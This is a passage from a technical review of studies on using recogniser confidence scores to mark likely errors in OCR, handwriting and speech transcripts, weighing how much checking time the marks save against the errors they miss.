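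NIST used a similar method to prepare the answer keys for its tests. Wilson and colleagues call the process fast and write that a checker could view 1,024 or more characters at once, in a context that made wrong classifications easy to detect. They give no times or detection rates, so this is an observation by experienced users, not an experimental result. At the error rates in the census test, a grid of 1,024 digits would contain about 36 errors from AEG or 16 from OCR Systems. Typing that many digits at Geist's speed would take eight and a half minutes, and looking over a grid is surely quicker.

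The grid produces false alarms too. Some of the students in the census test put a bar through their sevens, as many Europeans do, and a barred 7 looks odd among plain ones even when the software has read it correctly. The grid also shows each character without its context, so a checker may be unable to judge a badly written digit that would be obvious beside the other three digits of a year. It also can't show characters that the software left out.

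Comparing two recognisers is another way to find errors made with high confidence. Wilson and colleagues suggest marking the characters on which two systems disagree and having a person decide each one. They timed a related procedure, in which software stopped at any character that either of two commercial systems had read differently from the text people were asked to write on the form. Processing 100 forms took about 20 minutes without these stops and 75 minutes with them. Displaying the characters took up part of the extra 33 seconds per form.

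Comparing two systems' output can't reveal an error that both make, and in the census test the most accurate systems tended to make the same errors. The method should work best with two systems that recognize text in very different ways.

### Transcription by vision-language models

Vision-language models, which take in an image and generate text, can transcribe a page without first cutting it into characters. They generate the text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each token depends on both the image and the text so far. Every token has a probability, which some models make available to the user, so these models seem to provide a confidence score for each word without extra work.

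Multiplying token probabilities tends to give lower scores to words with more tokens. If a surname consists of four tokens with a probability of 0.95 each, its score is 0.81, while a common word that is a single token with the same probability scores 0.95. A threshold of 0.9 would mark the surname and pass the common word, although every token was equally probable. Wilson and colleagues had the same problem with answers made up of several characters. They advised converting the scores into true probabilities before multiplying them, because otherwise the product would be a very poor guide to which answers were right.

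The probability a model gives a word depends on the language as well as the ink. If a parish register has the surname "Smyth" in faded handwriting and the model prints "Smith", the wrong spelling may get a high probability because it is common. Kuhn and colleagues found that the neural scores of current speech recognisers tend to overstate confidence, which is a reason to suspect the same in scanned text, though not evidence of it. Until someone has compared a model's scores with correct text from similar pages, it would be unwise to let a checker skip the words that score well.

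Fluent errors also mean that the checker has to compare the whole text with the image, because nothing in the transcript shows that "Smith" should be "Smyth" or that 1874 should be 1847. In the calculation above, a page with only 5 errors takes 225 seconds to correct, 200 of them spent reading and comparing. Good marks could save a far larger share of the time on that page than on one with 50 errors, where fixing takes longer than reading. But a checker who compares only the marked words can't notice fluent errors in the others.

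Running an older OCR program on the same page would give the position of each word, which a checker needs to jump to the right part of the image and which a plain transcript from a vision-language model lacks. It would also supply a second reading that depends more on the shapes of the letters. The older program might read the surname as "Smyth" or "Srnyth", and the word would be marked because either differs from "Smith". If the model had skipped a line, the older program would probably still have printed something there. To test whether these marks are any better than the model's own probabilities, an evaluator could use the Nevada method, ranking the words by each kind of doubt and counting how many errors an editor could fix by checking the most doubtful 0.5%.

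## Lecture transcripts in which only doubtful words are checked

Census typists saw only the characters that the machine had rejected, and everything else went into the database unread. Researchers at the Universitat Politècnica de València tried the same approach on whole texts, first old manuscripts and then recorded lectures. Their software shows a person the words with the lowest confidence scores, and nobody reads the rest. As in the Tokyo model, this can save far more time than marking words in a text that someone reads in full, but it leaves most unmarked errors in place.

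### An error limit or a fixed amount of checking

In *Balancing error and supervision effort in interactive-predictive handwriting recognition*, Serrano, Sanchís and Juan (2010) let the user decide how many errors to tolerate. The software calculated how much checking this required by estimating the number of errors in the unchecked words, based on the words already checked.

The simplest way to estimate the number of errors in the unchecked words is to assume that they are wrong as often as the checked ones. Suppose someone has checked the 20 most doubtful words in a text of 100 and found 12 errors, a rate of 60%. Applying that rate to the other 80 words gives an estimate of 48 errors, when the true number might be 8. To reduce this bias, the software kept separate error rates for the word with the lowest confidence in each line, the second lowest, the third lowest and all the others.

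In *Active Interaction and Learning in Handwritten Text Transcription*, Serrano, Giménez and colleagues (2011) tested the method on part of a Spanish manuscript from 1891, with a simulated user whose corrections were always right. Allowing one error per line of about 11 words saved 29% of the checking, and allowing two saved 49%.

The software's error estimates were still too high, so users had to check more words than necessary. Serrano, Civera and colleagues (2014), in *Effective Balancing Error and User Effort in Interactive Handwriting Recognition*, divided the confidence scale into bands and counted how often the words in each band had been wrong on earlier pages. They tested this on a manuscript from 1545 with an error limit of 9%. The simulated user had to check 67% of the words with the old method, which left a word error rate of 7%, and 51% with the new one, which left a rate of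 about 9%.

Checking half the words is a lot of work, and it still leaves an error in almost every line. Better estimates could not solve this, because almost a quarter of the errors in the manuscript scored above the threshold that best separated right words from wrong ones. Over 40% of all words had a confidence score of 1.

Checking a fixed number of words is simpler. If the user has time for 150 words, the software presents the 150 with the lowest scores. This left about as many errors as setting a limit did, for the same number of words checked. Each further check is less useful than the last, as it was with the census digits. *Interactive Handwriting Recognition with Limited User Effort* (Serrano, Giménez and colleagues, 2014) found that the most doubtful word in a line was wrong 80% of the time and the second most doubtful 60%.

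### Correcting one word can fix another

A correction also gives the recogniser new information about the nearby words. If the software reads the line again with the corrected words fixed in place, it may remove errors in words that nobody checked. Serrano, Giménez and colleagues give an example from the 1891 manuscript, in which the user checks three words.

| | Text |
|---|---|
| Manuscript | cuatro dias despues de la ratificacion, esto es el 20 de Octubre |
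| First reading | cetro dias despues de la ratificacion este es el la de este |
| Three corrections, no new reading | cetro dias despues de la ratificacion, este es el 20 de Octubre |
| Three corrections, then one new reading | cuatro dias despues de la ratificacion, esto es el 20 de Octubre |
| A new reading after each correction | cuatro dias despues de la estimacion esto es el 20 de Octubre |

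"Cetro" and the first "este" had confidence scores of 0.92 and 0.90, so most displays would leave them unmarked. The system corrected both when it reread the line once, after the user's last correction. Rereading the line after each correction did worse here, because the first rereading changed "ratificacion" to "estimacion" and the user never checked that word.

The two schedules gave equally accurate text over whole manuscripts. Each new reading took about 30 seconds, so it makes sense to reread only after the user has finished the line. On the 1545 manuscript, rereading lowered the WER by 5 percentage points when the user checked one word per line, and by 2.5 points when the user checked four. On the 1891 manuscript, it helped only when the user checked one or two words per line.

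### Single words are hard to hear

In *Advances in Interactive Speech transcription*, Sánchez Cortina (2012) adapted the error limit to speech. The recogniser transcribed about an hour of recordings, a simulated user corrected the doubtful words, and the software retrained the recogniser before the next hour. The table gives results for about 15 hours of people reading newspaper text aloud.

| Error limit | Words checked | WER left |
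|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | 26.4% |
| 20% | 36.1% | 11.4% |
| 10% | 59.5% | 5.8% |
| 5% | 76.0% | 2.9% |

Here too, the user had to check more words than were needed to meet the limit. Even after the user had checked 76% of the words, the rest still had about one error for every eight words.

Real listeners would probably do worse than the simulated one, who understood every clip. Spoken words run together, whereas a handwritten word is usually legible on its own, and a clip that starts a tenth of a second late can sound like a different word. Sánchez Cortina also points out that someone who hears isolated words may not grasp the topic or notice when it changes.

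### The lecturer trials

The València group then tried the idea with users. *Efficiency and usability study of innovative computer-aided transcription strategies for video lecture repositories* (Valor Miró, Silvestre-Cerdà and colleagues, 2015) reports on 27 lecturers at the university who signed up to correct transcripts of their own videos, usually about ten minutes long.

Each lecturer corrected the full transcript of the first video while it played. For the second and third videos, the software showed only the doubtful words, in red, starting with those with the lowest confidence. It played each one with one word on either side, and the lecturer confirmed or corrected it. The software usually selected 10% to 20% of the words, and lecturers could change this share or go back to full editing. For the last two videos, lecturers checked the doubtful words first. The software then transcribed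 the video again, and they corrected the new transcript in full.

| Method | Videos | Minutes of work per minute of video | WER before | WER after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full editing, first video | 20 | 5.4 | not reported | 0% |
| Doubtful words only | 18 | 2.2 | not reported | 8.0% |
| Full editing, chosen instead of doubtful words | 22 | 5.2 | 19.5% | 0% |
| Doubtful words, then full editing | 26 | 1.4 + 3.9 | 28.4% | 0% |

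In an earlier study, typing a transcript from scratch took 10.1 minutes per minute of video. The zeros in the last column are true by definition because the researchers treated the fully edited text as correct, so any errors the lecturers overlooked aren't counted.

Checking only doubtful words took about 40% as long as full editing, but the share of errors it removed is less clear. Valor Miró and colleagues say the confidence scores identified about half of the errors, which would put the starting WER at about 16%. If these videos instead started at 19.5%, like those that lecturers chose to edit in full, checking removed 59% of the errors. Valor Miró, Spencer and colleagues had reported a lower figure for the same trials in *Evaluating intelligent interfaces for post-editing automatic transcriptions of online video lectures* (2014), where they wrote that checking 15% of the words typically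 caught about 40% of the errors and left about one word in ten wrong.

Checking only doubtful words saves time but leaves some errors uncorrected. In the time it takes to play a video once, lecturers lowered the WER by 4.6 points on average when they checked only doubtful words and by 3.9 points when they edited in full. The difference was not statistically significant (p = .49), and Valor Miró and colleagues conclude that the two methods are equally efficient. But the results are compatible with checking only doubtful words being anywhere from a third less efficient than full editing to about 70% more efficient. Lecturers also chose which method to use, so those with better transcripts may have been more willing to check only the doubtful words.

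In the two-round method, the lecturers' corrections lowered the WER from 28.4% to 25.0%. Retraining the recogniser on each lecturer's speech and transcribing the video again lowered it to 18.7%, so this step removed nearly twice as many errors as the lecturers had. The retraining needed about 25 minutes of corrected speech per lecturer, most of it from the earlier videos. With only the roughly 4 minutes from the first round, the WER would have been 24.0%.

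The two rounds together took 5.3 minutes per minute of video, almost the same as full editing in the first phase. Valor Miró and colleagues still count this as a gain in efficiency because, after they allowed for practice, lecturers removed 4.7 points of word error rate (WER) for each minute of work per minute of video, compared with 3.2 in the first phase. However, lecturers can remove errors faster when a transcript has more of them. In the first phase, the minutes of work per minute of video roughly followed the formula 2.025 × ln(WER), which gives 6.8 for a WER of 28.4%. At that rate, full editing alone would remove 4.2 points for each minute of work per minute of video, so about two thirds of the apparent gain could come from starting with worse transcripts.

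### Why lecturers wanted to edit everything

Only 12 of the 23 lecturers in the second phase checked a whole video by looking at just the doubtful words. The others went back to full editing, mainly, they said, because they wanted a perfect transcript, however long it took. Lecturers gave full editing an average satisfaction score of 9.1 out of 10, compared with 7.8 for the two-round method and 7.2 for checking only doubtful words. They disliked having to set aside two sessions for the same video in the two-round method.

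Some of the dissatisfaction was with the software, which didn't let lecturers correct words outside the text boxes, expand a box by more than a few words, or go back to an earlier box. A better editor might have kept more lecturers, but it would not have given them the perfect transcript they wanted.

They did like the red words and suggested showing them during full editing too. Vertanen and Kristensson tested that kind of display, which carries the risk that people check the unmarked words less carefully.

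The participants were also correcting their own lectures, which their students would see. Valor Miró and colleagues suspect that students or casual users would care more about time, especially with videos longer than half an hour, but they did not test this.

### How many errors must remain?

Suppose a 1,000-word transcript has 100 errors and the display marks 60 of them. A person who corrects all 60 leaves 40, a WER of 4%, and no amount of care with the marked words will lower it. In general,

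WER left = starting WER × (1 − coverage)

People also overlook some marked errors. If they find 92% of them, as Vertanen and Kristensson's participants did, about 45 errors remain.

The lecturer trials help to estimate how much time checking only doubtful words saves. During full editing, lecturers spent about 1.4 seconds on each correct word, mostly listening, and 4.4 seconds on each wrong one. Deleting an extra word took 2.1 seconds, and typing in a missing one took 5.2. At these speeds, editing all of a 1,000-word transcript takes about 28 minutes.

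If the display marks 150 words, 60 of them wrong, the same speeds give a little over 6 minutes, but starting and stopping a clip for every word must take extra time. Allowing 2 seconds per word brings the total to 11 minutes, or 41% of the time for full editing, which is consistent with the trials. The next table keeps the number of marked words at 150 and varies the coverage.

| Coverage | Errors left | WER left | Time saved | Time saved per error left |
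|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 60 | 6% | 17 min | 17 s |
| 60% | 40 | 4% | 16 min | 25 s |
| 80% | 20 | 2% | 15 min | 46 s |
| 95% | 5 | 0.5% | 15 min | 176 s |

The last column shows the break-even point. With 60% coverage, checking only the doubtful words is worthwhile if an error left in the text does less than 25 seconds' worth of harm. Better confidence scores hardly change the time saved, but they make the method suitable for texts in which errors matter more. Marking more words also raises coverage but reduces the time saved, and Sánchez Cortina's results suggest that the savings shrink fast.

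The València methods described here measure effort mainly by the number of words checked, although a wrong word takes about three times as long to check as a right one. According to *Transcribing Against Time* (2017), later systems choose which passages to check by estimating the errors in each passage and the time needed to correct them.

### Search indexes and published captions

An error in a search index usually does little harm. Serrano Martínez-Santos (2014), in *Interactive Transcription of Old Text Documents*, gives search engines as an example of a use that tolerates some errors. If a lecturer says "enzyme" ten times and the recogniser gets one wrong, a search will still find the lecture. The exception is a name or technical term that the recogniser doesn't know, because it will get that word wrong every time. Retraining on the corrections can help by adding new words to the recogniser's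 vocabulary, but only if at least one of the wrong versions gets a confidence score low enough for somebody to check it.

The lecturers who insisted on full editing of published captions were probably right, at least for videos with a large audience. At 150 words a minute, 40 errors in 1,000 words means six errors a minute. If 300 students watch the video and each loses one second to each error, an error wastes 300 seconds in total, 12 times the break-even point. Checking only the doubtful words makes more sense for a video that hardly anyone watches, or for an archive that would otherwise have no corrected transcripts.

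A better recogniser makes checking only the marked words more attractive, even if its confidence scores are no better at separating right words from wrong ones. Suppose the transcript has 20 errors instead of 100, and the display still marks 60% of the errors and 10% of the correct words. Only about one mark in nine is now an error, but checking the marked words takes 7 minutes and leaves 8 errors, while full editing still takes 24 minutes, nearly all of it spent on words that are already right. The break-even point rises from 25 seconds per error to about 128, which makes checking only the marked words worthwhile for captions with 100 viewers, but still not for captions with 300.

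## Tests with current speech recognisers, on screen and by ear

Speech recognisers now make far fewer errors than Suhm's did. Kuhn and colleagues tested how well current confidence scores identify the remaining errors, then had 36 people correct transcripts with and without marks. As far as the researchers know, all nine recognisers they chose are end-to-end systems, in which a neural network turns sound directly into text.

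### Nine recognisers on the same recordings

Each recogniser transcribed the same 90 English recordings, all three minutes long. Software lined up the output with correct transcripts, which gave 394,348 pairs of words. For each transcript, Kuhn and colleagues then picked the threshold with the highest F1 score, a common way to balance precision against coverage:

F1 = 2 × precision × coverage / (precision + coverage)

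F1 is low if either precision or coverage is low. Precision of 50% and coverage of 60% give an F1 of 55%. If 10% of the words in a transcript are wrong, marking every word gives 100% coverage but only 10% precision, so F1 is 18%.

| Recogniser | WER | Average confidence | Average best threshold | Coverage | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speechmatics | 5% | 0.99 | 0.87 | 50% | 49% |
| AssemblyAI | 6% | 0.92 | 0.55 | 36% | 46% |
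| Amazon | 8% | 0.98 | 0.92 | 56% | 52% |
| Rev AI | 8% | 0.95 | 0.87 | 64% | 49% |
| Whisper | 8% | 0.94 | 0.70 | 54% | 48% |
| Deepgram | 12% | 0.94 | 0.81 | 59% | 55% |
| SpeechText.AI | 13% | 0.98 | 0.93 | 41% | 54% |
| IBM | 15% | 0.87 | 0.77 | 60% | 52% |
| Google | 24% | 0.94 | 0.94 | 50% | 41% |

About half the marks were false alarms, and about half the errors were unmarked. In practice the marks would be worse, because finding the best threshold requires a correct transcript, which a corrector doesn't have. For Whisper, OpenAI's recogniser, the best threshold averaged 0.70 with a standard deviation of 0.22, so 0.5 would have suited some recordings and 0.9 others. The best threshold for a recording also partly reflects chance. At a word error rate of 5%, a recording of average length (466 words) has only about 23 errors, so adjusting the threshold to catch two or three of them improves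 the figures for that recording but may not help with the next.

The figures in the table also leave out the 7,489 words that the recognisers dropped. By a rough calculation from the error rates, the nine recognisers made about 41,500 errors, so dropped words were about 18% of them. If that share were the same for every recogniser, counting dropped words as unmarked errors would lower coverage from 36–64% to about 30–52%.

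Speechmatics had the lowest WER but not the most useful confidence scores. Its marks covered 50% of the errors, while Rev AI's covered 64% with the same precision. The census digit readers differed in the same way, but by more.

Another measure, the area under the curve (AUC), doesn't depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a wrong word picked at random has a lower score than a right word picked at random, so useless scores would give 50%. Google's scores had an AUC of 68%, while Amazon's and Rev AI's had the highest, 87%. Kuhn and colleagues report that an earlier study of older recognisers found similar values.

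Average confidence scores were a fairly good guide to which transcripts had the most errors. The rank correlation between a transcript's average confidence and its word error rate was between −0.42 and −0.88, where −1 would mean that transcripts with lower confidence always had higher error rates. An editor with 50 recordings to correct could use these averages to decide where to start, even if the scores for single words were too unreliable to follow.

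### Why neural recognisers overstate their confidence

Scores are well calibrated if, for example, 90% of the words that score 0.9 are right. Google's scores averaged 0.94, which would mean that about 6% of its words were wrong if they were well calibrated, but its word error rate was 24%. That rate also counts missed words, which have no score, but these probably explain only part of the gap. AssemblyAI's scores were slightly too low on average, so not every neural recogniser is overconfident.

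A neural recogniser gives each possible next token (a word or a piece of one) a raw score, and a formula called softmax turns the raw scores into probabilities:

probability of a token = e^(its raw score) / sum of e^(raw score) over all tokens

Suppose three tokens have raw scores of 5, 3 and 1. Their probabilities are 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. If the raw scores double to 10, 6 and 2, the order stays the same, but the first token's probability rises to 0.98.

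The network is trained to give the correct token a probability close to 1. Even after it gets nearly all its training examples right, it can improve its training results by making the raw scores larger. The raw scores stay large on new recordings, where the network makes more mistakes.

Each probability also depends on the words the recogniser has already printed. If it has printed "New" where the speaker said "knew", it may then print "York" for "your" with a high probability, because "York" often follows "New". A word lattice keeps many alternative sentences, which could reveal that a word is uncertain. *Identifying and Calibrating Overconfidence in Noisy Speech Recognition* (Huo, Zhang and Tang, 2025) explains that end-to-end systems such as Whisper no longer produce lattices, so designers use the softmax probabilities instead.

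Some softmax scores are too low. Many recognisers use beam search, which follows several candidate sentences at once and chooses the one with the best total score. The chosen sentence may contain a token that ranked second at its own step. Such a token can't have more than half the probability, so it scores at most 0.5 even if it is right. Jia and Van hamme (2026), in *Leveraging Beam Search Information for Confidence Estimation in E2E ASR*, identify this as a systematic source of underconfidence. On a display that marks low-confidence words, correct tokens with such low scores would become false alarms.

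Better calibration doesn't necessarily give better marks. A recogniser that gets 95% of words right and gives every word a score of 0.95 is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't distinguish errors from correct words. If a designer lowers all the scores without changing their order, they must also lower the threshold to mark the same words, but the possible combinations of coverage and precision stay the same.

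Jia and Van hamme trained a small add-on to correct the scores of a recogniser for English audiobooks. It cut the average gap between word scores and actual accuracy from 1.7 percentage points to 0.35, but it also lowered the AUC from 93% to 90%. On crowd-sourced recordings unlike the training data, where the WER was 46%, the add-on still left a gap of 19 points. When they trained it on crowd-sourced recordings, the gap fell to 2.3 points and the AUC rose from 79% to 89%. A firm that already has corrected transcripts of similar recordings could therefore mark doubtful words noticeably better, but the makers of a general-purpose product can't count on having such transcripts.

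Noise makes the confidence scores less reliable. Huo and colleagues ran Whisper on 400 sentences with added noise and counted the tokens that were wrong but scored at least 0.7. When the noise was much louder than the speech, these made up 11% of all tokens. A display that marks only tokens scoring below 0.7 would have left them all unmarked. Selectively lowering suspicious scores cut the figure to 6.6%, but hardly improved how well the scores separated right tokens from wrong ones.

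Even in their quieter recordings, the separation between right and wrong tokens was weak. At the threshold where the two error rates were equal, a display would have missed about 25% of the wrong tokens and marked about 25% of the right ones. At those rates, in a 100-word transcript with 5 errors, it would mark about 4 errors and 24 correct words.

### What the makers publish about their scores

Designers who buy a recogniser often know little about its scores. According to AssemblyAI's *How are word/transcript level confidence scores calculated?*, its scores come from softmax values combined with language-model probabilities. Google Cloud's *Chirp 3 Transcription* lists word-level confidence as unsupported and warns that the returned value "isn't truly a confidence score". A designer who missed that warning could easily build a display around a number with no documented meaning.

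Deepgram's *Understanding word confidence scores* describes the company's scores as calibrated and suggests two ways to use them. One is to mark words that score below about 0.65, which should give few false alarms but catch only the most obvious errors. The other is to estimate the number of wrong words from the average score and mark that many. In Kuhn and colleagues' test, Deepgram's average score was 0.94, so the second method would have marked about 60 words in 1,000. The word error rate was 12%, or about 120 errors per 1,000 words, so about half the errors would have gone unmarked even if every mark had been on an error. Deepgram may have improved its models since then.

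Amazon does not disclose how it calculates its confidence scores, according to *ConFides* (Ha, Lim and colleagues, 2024). Ha, Lim and colleagues worked with intelligence analysts to build a transcript editor that underlines words according to these scores, but they had not yet tested it with users. In their worked example, an analyst searches President Nixon's White House tapes for the date two giant pandas were due in the United States. The transcript gives "April 1st" with a score of 100%, and the analyst decides not to play the recording. Skipping it seems unwise, because the analyst specifically needs the date and listening would take only a few seconds.

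### Thirty-six people correcting recordings live

For the user study, Kuhn and colleagues asked native German speakers to correct three Whisper transcripts with word error rates between 5.5% and 6.3%. Participants edited each transcript while the recording played and could not replay it. A wavy red line, like a spelling checker's, marked the doubtful words. Each participant used three displays, one for each transcript, in varying order.

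| Display | Threshold | Words marked | Average fall in WER |
|---|---|---|---|
| No marks | none | 0% | 47% |
| Balanced marks | 0.70 to 0.88 | about 4% | 48% |
| Heavy marks | 0.99 | 13% to 21% | 45% |

These differences could easily be due to chance (p = .77). Given how much the results varied, balanced marks could plausibly have changed the fall in WER by about −7 to +9 percentage points. A large benefit is therefore unlikely, but the experiment could easily have missed one of 3 or 4 points.

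The task may have left little room for the marks to help. People had to keep up with the recording, so the marks could help them fix more errors but not finish sooner. A transcript of average length would have about 28 errors. At the Tokyo model's 5 seconds per error, fixing them all would take 140 of the 180 seconds, while the recording kept playing. If people had already noticed more errors than they could fix, pointing out more would not have helped them.

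The result therefore applies best to live captioning, where an editor works under the same time pressure. Kuhn and colleagues expect marks to be ineffective even when people can take their time, but they did not test this.

### Marked errors may have been easier to notice anyway

With balanced marks, people were more likely to change a marked error than an unmarked one (odds ratio 2.64, plausible range 1.87 to 3.73). At that ratio, if people changed 45% of the unmarked errors, they would change about 68% of the marked ones.

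As with the shaded voicemail transcripts, the marked and unmarked errors were different errors, so the marks may not have caused the difference. Whisper's low-scoring errors may include more garbled words that anyone would notice. Some participants corrected each transcript without marks, so Kuhn and colleagues could have compared the same errors with and without marks, as in the 2008 experiment.

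The plausible range for the odds ratio is probably too narrow as well. The statistical test treats every correction as independent, but the three transcripts contained only about 80 different errors. A few glaring errors that happened to be marked could have raised the ratio considerably, because many participants would have fixed them.

With heavy marks, the odds ratio was only 1.31, and the plausible range (0.84 to 2.03) includes 1, which would mean no difference. Kuhn and colleagues conclude that marks draw attention as long as there aren't too many. That is plausible. Even if every error had been marked, more than half the heavy marks would have been on correct words, and people who keep finding correct words underlined in red have good reason to stop checking the marks.

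But the ratio could have fallen even if people paid no attention to marks on either display. Raising the threshold to 0.99 adds higher-scoring errors to the marked group. If those errors are harder to notice, people will change a smaller share of the marked errors, and the ratio will drop.

### Ratings and a puzzling count of preferences

Participants clearly preferred balanced marking to heavy marking. On a scale from 1 (very irritating) to 7 (very helpful), they gave balanced marks 4.1, close to the midpoint, and heavy marks 3.3. They rated the correctness of the marks at 3.6 for balanced marking and 2.9 for heavy marking. Kuhn and colleagues describe the ratings for balanced marks as positive, but "neutral" would be more accurate.

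Sixteen people commented on the marks. Ten found them irritating, and seven wrote that they ignored them after a while. Three had been optimistic before trying them, much like the caption readers who preferred plain text after using confidence marking.

The final preferences are harder to interpret because the counts add up to 40, but only 36 people took part. The paper lists 16 people who preferred no marks, 18 who preferred balanced marks, 4 who preferred heavy marks and 2 with no preference. Some people may have chosen two displays, or one of the numbers may be wrong. It is still fairly safe to say that few people wanted heavy marks and that opinion was split between balanced marks and none, but the two-vote lead for balanced marks is not evidence that more people preferred them.

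### Slowing down doubtful results

People who use a smart speaker or can't see a screen have to check a transcript by ear. Nowrin and Vertanen tested a spoken form of confidence marking in *Using Confidence Scores to Improve Eyes-free Detection of Speech Recognition Errors*, a 2025 conference paper. Each of 48 sighted volunteers read out 40 short phrases, half of which contained an unusual word such as a name or an abbreviation. Google's recogniser transcribed the phrases with a word error rate of 15%, and a synthetic voice read each transcript back once. The volunteers then judged whether it matched the phrase they had read.

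A result counted as doubtful if the score for the whole phrase was below 0.93. The voice normally spoke at 200 words a minute and slowed to 140.

| How the voice read the results | Correct judgements | Time to listen and answer |
|---|---|---|
| All at normal speed | 80% | 4.52 s |
| All slowly | 76% | 5.43 s |
| Only doubtful results slowly | 85% | 4.85 s |
| Normal speed, with a beep before doubtful results | 79% | 5.42 s |

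In their abstract, Nowrin and Vertanen report a 12% relative improvement in error detection from slowing only the doubtful results. This compares 85% with the 76% scored when the voice read everything slowly, a significant difference (p = .002). But commercial voices normally speak at about 200 words a minute, so the 80% scored at that speed is the more useful baseline. Slowing only the doubtful results added a third of a second per phrase and raised the score by 5 points over normal speed, an increase that was not significant (p = .1), as they acknowledge in their conclusion.

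These percentages include the times people correctly accepted a result with no errors, so they aren't detection rates. People could also score well without listening to the words. In a pilot, the 0.93 threshold flagged 85% of the results with errors and 25% of those without, so someone who answered "error" whenever the voice slowed down would have been right between 75% and 85% of the time.

The beep gave people the same information, though, and they scored only 79% with it. Slower speech may help because it gives people more time to hear each word in the results where they need it. But the difference between slowing and beeping wasn't significant either, so we can't tell from this experiment whether that's the reason.

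People were much worse at locating errors than at judging whether there were any. Across all four conditions, they located 49% of the errors, although they could see the original phrase while answering. They located 62% of the missing words but only 2% of the extra ones, whereas on a screen missing words had been the hardest to find. A listener who knows the phrase can notice that a word is missing, but an extra word passes quickly and can't be reread. There were too few errors to compare the four conditions on this measure.

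As with the screen displays, people's opinions were a poor guide to their performance. Participants did best when the voice slowed for doubtful results, but only 86% agreed that errors were easy to identify in that condition, the lowest figure of the four conditions.

### Recognisers built on language models

In some newer recognisers, a neural network called an encoder converts the sound into numbers, and a large language model uses them to write the transcript. If the encoder provides too little information about the sound, the language model relies more on what people usually say. *Rethinking Entropy Allocation in LLM-based ASR* (2026) describes how this can produce plausible text that the recording doesn't fully support.

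Asking a model whether its transcript will be reliable doesn't seem to work. In *Audio LLMs Know When They Can't Hear You* (2026), researchers at Apple and the University of California San Diego asked language models that accept speech whether their transcripts would be reliable. The models usually answered yes, even though some transcripts were poor. Uncertainty in the generated text was also a weak guide, but a small predictor that used the encoder's internal values worked much better. It rates a whole recording before the model transcribes it, so it could warn a corrector about a bad recording but couldn't mark individual words.

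Whisper's decoder also generates text one token at a time, and it sometimes outputs fluent sentences that nobody spoke. Whisper has three built-in signals of trouble, including the average token probability. *From Text Metrics to Model Internals* (2026) reports that a classifier trained on these signals to detect invented text reached an F1 of only 23.6%.

Software trained to find errors does better than raw probabilities. In *Ask, Don't Guess*, Parashar, Jyothi and Sarawagi (2026) built a scorer for a current NVIDIA recogniser that transcribes speech as it arrives. The scorer uses the recogniser's internal values as well as its output probabilities. They compared it with entropy, which measures how widely the recogniser spreads its probability over different tokens, on recordings from distant microphones. They counted a token as wrong if the recogniser's output was different for the same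 speech recorded by a close microphone. The table shows coverage with the threshold set so that 50% or 70% of the marks are right.

| Recordings | Entropy, 50% precision | Trained scorer, 50% precision | Entropy, 70% precision | Trained scorer, 70% precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMI (meetings) | 23.8% | 61.7% | 4.0% | 32.5% |
| NOTSOFAR-1 (meetings) | 28.6% | 68.7% | 6.3% | 39.4% |
| CHiME-6 (dinner parties) | 49.7% | 80.3% | 18.5% | 49.4% |
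| DiPCo (dinner parties) | 29.0% | 36.6% | 11.0% | 10.0% |

On three of the four sets, the trained scorer found far more errors at the same precision. But with 70% of the marks correct, it would still leave at least half the errors unmarked on every set. The scorer was also trained on the same kind of recordings as it was tested on, and between 16% and 25% of the tokens were wrong, which makes high precision easier to reach than in a transcript with few errors. Parashar and colleagues use the scores to ask the speaker to repeat a phrase, which gives the recogniser new evidence but works only while the speaker is still there.

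A recogniser can also learn to print a placeholder instead of a doubtful word, much like the tilde in older OCR output. In *RAS*, Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) trained the smallest version of Whisper to do this. They scored transcripts by the share of correct words minus penalties for errors and placeholders. To set the placeholder penalty, they asked 42 people which of two transcripts seemed more reliable. The answers implied that a placeholder is about half as bad as a wrong word.

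On clear audiobook recordings, replacing every wrong or missing word, and no others, with a placeholder would have raised the score by 0.043. Replacing low-confidence words achieved 11% of that gain, and the trained recogniser achieved 49%. The 42 people compared transcripts but did not correct any, so it remains unclear whether a corrector works faster with a gap than with an underlined guess that may well be right.

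## Why the studies disagree and when marking pays

People worked 13% faster with marks in one experiment and 17% slower in another, but neither result is strong enough to show that the marks changed their speed. The tasks also differed, since some participants had to fix every error while others could stop when they liked. Most of the studies timed the typing along with the search for errors.

For *Optimizing Computer-Assisted Transcription Quality with Iterative User Interfaces*, Sperber, Neubig and colleagues (2016) had nine people correct difficult parts of four TED talks. Software picked out stretches of up to 15 words, most of them low-confidence, and people could play the audio for each as they worked. In two of the displays they edited the recogniser's text directly, and one of these also showed a second copy of the text above the editing box with the doubtful words in red. People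 lowered the average word error rate from 17.6% to 13.1% without the red marking and to 13.4% with it.

| Study | Task | WER | Finding tested alone? | Every error to be fixed? | Time with marks | Marked errors found | Unmarked errors found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suhm, Myers and Waibel, 2001 | Correcting dictation by speech and pen | 25% | No | Yes | 17% longer | | |
| Endo and colleagues, 2002 | Correcting simulated errors in a text editor | 10–19% | No | Yes | 13% shorter | | |
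| Vertanen and Kristensson, 2008 | Clicking on errors in dictated paragraphs | 8.5% | Yes | No | 8% longer | +11 points | −11 points |
| Valor Miró and colleagues, 2015 | Checking only the doubtful words in lectures | | No | No | About 60% shorter | | Not read |
| Sperber and colleagues, 2016 | Editing doubtful stretches of talks | 18% | No | No | Almost the same | | |
| Kuhn and colleagues, 2025 | Editing while the recording plays | 5.5–6.3% | No | No | | | |
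| Nowrin and Vertanen, 2025 | Judging phrases by ear | 15% | Yes | No | 7% longer | | |

The 2006 voicemail study has no row because, according to Vertanen, it never compared shaded transcripts with unshaded ones.

Correction times vary less across the studies than they seem to. Apart from the València lecturers, who skipped the unmarked words, times with marking ranged from 13% shorter to 17% longer than without it, and one small effect plus chance could produce all of these results. Word error rate doesn't explain the spread. People were slower with marking at error rates of 8.5%, 15% and 25%, and faster at a rate somewhere between 10% and 19%.

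Overall accuracy hardly changed. With marks, people found 3 percentage points more of the errors in the 2008 study and removed 1 point more in live editing. When people worked by ear, their judgements were correct 5 points more often than at normal speed. None of these differences was statistically significant.

The last two columns are nearly empty because only Vertanen and Kristensson compared marked and unmarked errors with similar errors in text without marking. Any estimate of how the two effects balance therefore depends on data from sixteen people.

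### The break-even rule

Suppose that, without marks, people find a share m of the errors that the display would mark and a share u of the others. Marking raises the first detection rate by g points and lowers the second by l points. If k is the coverage, the overall detection rates are

without marks: k × m + (1 − k) × u

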